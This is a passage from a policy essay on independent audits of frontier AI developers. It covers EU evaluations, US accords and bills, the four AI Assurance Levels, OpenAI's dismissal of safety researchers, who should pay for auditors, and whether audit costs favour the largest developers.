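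The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose them through an open call, from its scientific panel or through its ordinary procurement rules, which suggests that it also pays them. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. Banning experts with such contracts would probably leave few candidates, since many leading evaluators work with the developers. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

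The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not require anyone to publish the results, and its confidentiality rules protect business secrets. The public might therefore learn little from an evaluation unless the Commission chose to release a summary or fined the provider.

### Voluntary promises in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented a one-page voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

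Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic said it would pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. METR and other non-profits planned to try out "elements" of the arrangement with their own money.

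Some of this work has begun at Anthropic, where METR relied on inside access for its October assessment of the company's research. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors on 9 October and promised details within weeks, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

In July 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would make outside checks part of federal law, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. One of its main provisions covers independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom, the policy group that proposed IVOs in 2025 and helped draft the bill, wants the government to license them to test whether companies meet safety criteria.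 OpenAI has supported that provision.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it when Democrats take the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that one industry coalition was already asking the new Congress to act.

Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would require outside audits but block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a newsletter on Washington policy. If Congress passed the draft before 2028, Illinois's first audit might never happen.

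### Practices and behaviour, but seldom numbers

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a good procedure for reporting incidents without checking whether last year's reports were complete.

The Illinois audit goes further because it covers compliance with every duty in the act, including incident reporting. But the act doesn't require developers to report a user count or a compute total, so auditors have no such filing to check.

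Illinois's emergency agency could probably change this by adding a compute figure to its disclosure statement, because the annual audit would then have to cover that figure. But a company that has wrongly placed all its models below the threshold still won't hire an auditor, because the audit requirement applies only to companies above it.

European evaluators have deeper access, but only to a model, not to the company's accounts. An expert with the weights and source code could count the active parameters exactly. Training compute can be estimated from that count and the number of training tokens, but the weights don't show how many tokens the developer used. The computers hosting the model might hold records of customers' requests, but the evaluator would need a reason to count them.

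The Commission can legally check the compute figure. The AI Act lets it evaluate a model when the provider's documents aren't enough to show whether the provider has met its duties, which include stating the compute used in training. If the total is in doubt, though, the Commission would learn more by requesting chip-hour and token records than by testing the model.

The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025), declared that mandatory reporting was needed to provide "timely and accurate information", but it dropped independent audits from the bill before passing it. The November recommendations would also require developers to disclose one compute figure, the amount of compute they use to automate AI development. The panel also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as an AI model designing its own successor without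 human input.

The new figure would need a careful counting rule. Suppose a developer's AI agents use 10^23 operations to write and plan experiments, and the experiments take 10^25. The developer could report either number as the compute it used to automate development, even though the second is a hundred times the first.

Lawmakers have good reason to care more about dangerous behaviour than about a compute total that is 10 per cent too low, but behaviour is harder to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A compute total for a finished training run doesn't have this problem.

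### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more information and rely less on trust.

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks but can take a few months. The auditor tests one AI system through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and reads a limited set of internal documents. For almost everything else, the auditor relies on the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The most thorough audits at the start of 2026 were at this level.

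An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. The auditor interviews staff in several departments and sees samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its compute, and information about past incidents. This is enough to reveal carelessness, or a gap between written policy and practice, in the areas the auditor samples. The paper warns that an AAL-2 audit can miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

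An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and lets the auditor examine any system or decision. The auditor has continuous access to internal messages about safety and security and uses compute accounting to look for undeclared training. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, signed messages from the chips, unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who reveal hidden compute. Several teams work separately so that a developer can't succeed by deceiving only one.

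The paper discusses compute directly. The entries for user counts, and most of those for incidents, are inferences from the access at each level.

| Level | Compute total | User count | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Taken on trust | Not checked | Mostly taken on trust |
| AAL-2 | Can confirm declared runs, but not rule out others | Possible only if the auditor also obtains usage logs | Can compare reports with interviews and a sample of records |
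| AAL-3 | Can rule out large undeclared runs | Can recount from the logs | Can search logs and messages for omissions |
| AAL-4 | Can detect fairly small undeclared runs | Can recount from logs that are hard to alter | Can detect most deliberate concealment |

No audit, at any level, can reveal an incident that nobody noticed and that left no trace in the logs. User counts are mostly outside the paper's scope, since its audits cover safety and security. They could matter for claims about addiction to AI, which the paper includes. If a developer says that 1 per cent of its users show signs of dependence, an auditor can't check the claim without knowing how many users there are.

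An auditor can also correctly approve a company's best-known product but miss a riskier internal model, a problem the paper calls "portfolio blindness". The same could happen with compute if an auditor carefully checked the total for a flagship model but never asked what else the company had trained.

The existing arrangements don't fit neatly into these levels. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site, less than a typical AAL-1 audit, but they read internal records that an AAL-1 auditor wouldn't normally see. A European evaluator could have AAL-3 access to a model without comparable access to the rest of the company. The Illinois audit would probably have to reach AAL-2, because an auditor who accepts a company's statements without checking them can't properly assess its internal controls.

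*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. It suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, since nobody has built a chip counter that is secure against the chip's owner. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from mandatory audits. The paper also recommends rules that would restrict such groups, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

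### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Auditors at AAL-2 and above need employees who will answer questions openly. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

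Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report from NPR, includes all three accounts.

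OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said OpenAI agreed with the letter's call to keep models open to monitoring and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

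Both sides agree that contact with an evaluator played some part. OpenAI's first statement said the violations included work involving an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with such a group. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the company's rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has kept its evidence private and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

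The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired will probably say less to the next evaluator. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were already afraid to speak, though he isn't a neutral witness.

California's AI whistleblower law would help little here, because it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Developers could give employees written rules on what employees may share with evaluators. A law that requires audits could also protect employees who answer an auditor's questions truthfully.

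### Who should choose and pay the checkers?

Auditors hired by AI developers have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors chosen by plants in Gujarat. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, and they could withdraw both. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they keep working with the auditors.

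Anthropic is paying Faculty directly but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to developers, a developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But the developer would still control how quickly an evaluator got documents and answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason.

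Auditors are scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for six months a year, the work would take 40 full-time people, or most of a group the size of METR. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies, which pay more than universities can.

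The experts also move between the groups that need them. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. A 12-month waiting period like California's makes auditors more independent but leaves fewer to choose from.

The shortage should be less severe for checking figures than for testing models, because accountants can do much of the work. Under California's AB 1405, licensed accounting firms already satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements automatically. Regulators could assign the few people who can test dangerous capabilities only to that testing.

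Government inspectors don't depend on developers for business, and a law can let them demand records from cloud companies as well as developers. They could also compare confidential figures from several developers and notice when two companies use the same term differently. A private auditor usually sees only its own clients' records and may have to keep each client's records secret from the others.

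Inspectors need money and protection from politicians. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

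A state agency with its own income would be less exposed to annual budget fights. Illinois can already charge large developers a fee that splits the cost of administering its law among them. A similar fee could pay for a small team of inspectors to read incident logs and for private accountants, assigned by the state, to check compute and user totals.

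## Does costly verification protect the largest developers?

If an audit costs about the same for every company, it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue at a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01 per cent at one that earns $50 billion. The smaller company would have less left for chips and engineers. It might sell to a larger rival, and other companies might never try to compete. A law written to control the largest developers could leave them with fewer competitors.

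The $5 million is only an illustration, since the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Opponents of state AI laws can cite few actual costs either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that such laws hurt start-ups, but its paper *The Evidence Gap* concedes that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs against the benefits.

The disadvantage to smaller developers depends on how much of the cost is fixed. An auditor has to learn the law and the developer's systems, and the developer has to build software that logs every job, whether it owns ten thousand chips or a million. Other work grows with the company. Suppose an audit costs $3 million plus 0.05 per cent of revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $3.25 million, or 0.65 per cent of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would pay $28 million, or 0.056 per cent. The smaller company's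 share would be about 12 times as large, compared with 100 times if the whole cost were fixed.

The cost of inspecting chips can grow almost in proportion to the number of chips a company has. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 500 chips that did undeclared work, an inspector needs 59 random inspections at a company with 10,000 chips, but about 5,990 at a company with a million.

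### Who makes the argument

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators it opposed Illinois's SB 315 partly because large incumbents can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can. But the law requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, and few start-ups earn that much.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that start-ups often lack even a general counsel, and can't easily withdraw a product from one state or pass their costs on to customers. Withdrawal is especially hard for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they can't stop somebody in New York from using a model even if they forbid it.

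Andreessen Horowitz supports thresholds based on revenue, which the state laws now include. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) rejects thresholds based on compute or training cost, because a start-up may need to spend heavily on training just to compete. However, one revenue cut-off it mentions with approval, $100 billion in a Texas proposal, would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, which both earned far less in 2025.

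Start-ups had a stronger complaint about California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against it with more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test for its heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million after further objections.

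Other trade groups then made almost the opposite complaint. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The governor's expert panel had also warned against thresholds based on company size. Following this advice would match the law more closely to the risk but also expose more small companies to the costs that NetChoice describes.

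Open-weight developers have complained about a different California law, the AI Transparency Act. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs together sought changes to it. A proposed clause would make developers revoke the licences of users who break certain rules, but open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable, and a cheaper audit wouldn't resolve that conflict.

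### Small companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's managers to report on its internal controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to test them. The costs include "a significant fixed component", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures for the median audit fee as a percentage of revenue:

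| Company's market value | 2003 | 2004, no controls report | 2004, with controls report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| $250 million to $500 million | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In 2004 the smallest companies with a controls report spent almost nine times as large a share of their revenue on audits as the largest did. The ratio was about the same in 2003, so audits already took a larger share of revenue at small companies before the new reports. The extra cost was about 0.5 per cent of revenue for the smallest companies, compared with 0.06 per cent for the largest.

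A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue would probably belong in the bottom row, where an audit costs 0.13 per cent of revenue, or $650,000. The real price is likely to be higher, because nobody yet has a routine for auditing frontier AI, whereas accountants have had decades of practice at financial audits.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the law's size limits to separate its effects from the many other differences between large and small companies. American companies could delay compliance if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was under $75 million. Foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay the auditor's part. A company with a float of $74 million should resemble one with $76 million in most respects except the new duty, so a sharp difference between them probably comes from the law.

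Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously but also imposed real costs, and that on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Sequence Inc. (2007), a forensic accounting firm, reports that an earlier paper with the same kind of design found that audit fees had "effectively doubled". As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Costs of Complying with SOX's Internal-Controls Audit Requirement* points out, these were the costs of initial compliance, so they may overstate the burden in later years.

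The study is good evidence that a mandatory audit can hurt companies near a size limit. It is much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because a company with a $75 million float is tiny compared with one that earns $500 million a year. A fall in market value measures the law's effect on shareholders, but AI audits are also supposed to protect people outside the company, so an audit could lower a developer's value and still be worth having.

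The $75 million limit also gave companies a reason to stay small. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) found that some companies kept their public float below the limit. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held and disclosed more bad news. Across all listed companies, though, relatively few clustered just below the limit, and the clustering almost disappeared after 2009.

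Exempting small companies also had a drawback. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* compared companies on either side of the size limit and found that the quality of financial reports declined significantly among the exempt companies but not among the others. It didn't measure what compliance would have cost the exempt companies, so it can't settle whether the exemption was a mistake.

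When small companies leave a market, the reason may be unclear. After a study of companies that gave up their stock market listings following Sarbanes-Oxley, one of the researchers told USC Gould School of Law that the findings could fit two explanations. The law may have burdened entrepreneurs, or it may have protected investors by driving out small companies with accounting problems. If an audit law led a small AI developer to stop training frontier models, regulators would have the same difficulty telling which explanation applied.

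### Europe's data protection law

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Soon afterwards, websites used about 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

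The website owners made these choices, so a small supplier could lose business even if it could afford to comply. Similarly, a hospital or bank might protect itself by buying only from audited AI developers, and a small developer exempt from audits would still lose the sale. But GDPR covers far more companies than the frontier AI laws do, and buyers of AI models may care more about price or performance than about an audit report.

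Perault and Ramaswamy cite another study of the European law, in which small companies' profits fell by 12 per cent and large companies' by less than 5 per cent. The study supports their claim that rules with many procedures can favour large companies, but it doesn't test a law that, like SB 315, excuses small companies from its most expensive duties.

### A developer just above the line

Developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audit, so the main concern is a company just above that threshold. If it earns $510 million, a $5 million audit still costs about 1 per cent of its revenue.

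If the company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit, its revenue would have to reach $525 million before the profit above the threshold covered the cost of the audit. A company expecting to finish the year between $500 million and $525 million might therefore delay some sales. Few developers are likely to land in this narrow range, especially if their revenue is doubling every year. The range would be wider if the company also counted the cost of writing a safety framework and preparing quarterly risk summaries, which become compulsory at the same revenue.

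A developer can stay below the compute threshold more easily. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 would probably make little difference to the model, and would free the company from every duty in the three state laws if it had trained nothing larger. Appenzeller and Perault mostly worry that such thresholds would include start-ups by accident, but companies can also stay below them deliberately.

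The time allowed for compliance may matter as much as the cost. Established developers will already have auditors who know their systems, while a newly covered company could have only 90 days to find an auditor and set up its record-keeping.

An audit looks less expensive when compared with the cost of training. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million, so a $5 million audit would add less than 4 per cent. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 per cent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. In that case, the whole project could cost $1.4 billion, and the audit would add less than 0.5 per cent.

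This comparison will become less reassuring as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 90%, the final run would cost $14 million and the audit would cost more than a third as much. DeepSeek estimates that V3's final training run cost about as much as the hypothetical audit. The state laws don't cover a model that small, but its cost shows why lawmakers should be careful about lowering the threshold without making audits cheaper.

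### Can an audit help an unknown company?

Customers may trust a famous developer's safety claims because it has a reputation to lose. An unknown developer has less to offer as proof, so a trusted audit could help it more. In a letter supporting California's SB 813, the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, similarly argued that the bill would give developers who exceed the minimum standard a credible way to show it (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, 2026). The law firm Cooley, which advises companies on such audits, also expects outside checks to raise confidence among customers and investors, but it cites no data.

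The benefit of an audit depends on how many customers the developer has. Suppose a business would pay $1 million a year for a model with verified safety claims, but $800,000 if the claims were unverified. A $5 million audit would pay for itself with 25 such customers, while a developer with ten would lose $3 million. So a voluntary audit is useful for an unknown company that already has substantial sales, but a very small company would need a cheaper one. The audit also has to be strict, because customers won't pay extra for a certificate that every developer can get.

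### Scarce auditors and a single chip maker

Requiring developers to hire auditors could create a second concentrated market, this one for auditing. Morrison Foerster explains that Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, which reduces the number of eligible auditors. Large accounting firms have the audit procedures and specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge, but few organisations have both. If demand exceeded supply, auditors could raise their prices or serve the largest developers first.

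NetChoice argues that the law requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist, under standards nobody has written. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage more people to enter the field. That seems reasonable, because few firms will train auditors for a service nobody has to buy. But the law doesn't guarantee that enough auditors will be ready by then, or that they will take on smaller developers.

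Hardware checks could strengthen one chip maker in the same way. If a regulator accepted only the signed messages that Nvidia's newer chips produce, a start-up with older or cheaper chips would have to replace them or move its work. Google could afford to develop an equivalent for its own chips. A rule that specified what the evidence must show, but not which technology must produce it, would also allow electricity readings and evidence from other suppliers' chips.

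Compute checks might even be easier for small developers than for large ones, because many small developers rent their chips from a cloud company that can confirm the chip-hours they used.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic also backed SB 53, and OpenAI supports the audit provision in the federal FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

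Their support fits the entrenchment argument. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already publishes safety frameworks and employs people to write them spends less on complying than a new competitor.

The same letter supports a more favourable explanation. Anthropic argued that, without a common rule, competition could give developers a growing incentive to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. A developer that sincerely wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules, so it would support the same law as a developer that wanted to keep rivals out.

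The details of what the companies supported are more informative than the fact that they supported it. Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens, which it would have little reason to do if it were trying to drive out start-ups. But its most serious competitors are probably other large developers and companies about to become large, which the exemption doesn't help. Anthropic was also among several groups whose requests shaped the amendments to SB 315. The amendments delayed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made large developers pay fees, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

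Large technology companies haven't all taken the same side. Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 315, counts Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners, according to Anintent's blog post *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*. A group with those partners would be less likely to oppose the bill's audits if they clearly benefited the largest companies. Legislators can learn more from the audits' costs and exemptions than from guessing at any company's motives.

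### Cheaper ways to check

Developers could share the cost of audits through a levy on revenue. Suppose ten developers have combined revenue of $200 billion and their audits cost $50 million in total. A levy of 0.025 per cent would cover the audits. The developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $125,000 instead of $5 million, and the one with $50 billion would pay $12.5 million. If every developer paid an equal fee, the smaller one would still pay $5 million. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public money and industry fees, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. Public money would spread the cost more widely, but legislators could cut it in any budget.

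A regulator could audit one developer in five each year, chosen at random. That would reduce the average cost to $1 million a year, but a small developer would still face a $5 million bill in the year it was picked unless a common fund paid. Random selection would also weaken deterrence, because about four out of five false filings would go unaudited. Because there are so few frontier developers, it makes more sense to check every compute total each year and choose at random which records to examine closely.

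A public body could supply a standard format for chip-hour records and software to check them, so that developers and auditors wouldn't each have to build their own. Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their tests on open models and share the methods, and that public bodies support common tools such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

One report could also serve several governments. If two more states copied Illinois and each demanded a separate audit, the smaller developer's audit costs would rise to $15 million, or 3 per cent of revenue. TechNet and the software trade group BSA warned that SB 813 could create standards that differ from those elsewhere. The July version of SB 813 included a provision to limit duplication by letting companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements. The draft Great American AI Act would require outside checks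 twice a year, which would double the cost if each check cost the same.

The state laws already have two tiers, but the requirements rise sharply at $500 million in revenue. A law could require limited assurance from developers just above that line and reasonable assurance from the largest. It could also separate the compute check from the full audit. Every company with a model near or above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, would file its chip-hours and let its cloud company confirm them, but only large developers would pay for a full audit. A small company with a powerful model would no longer go unchecked, and the check would cost it much less than $5 million.
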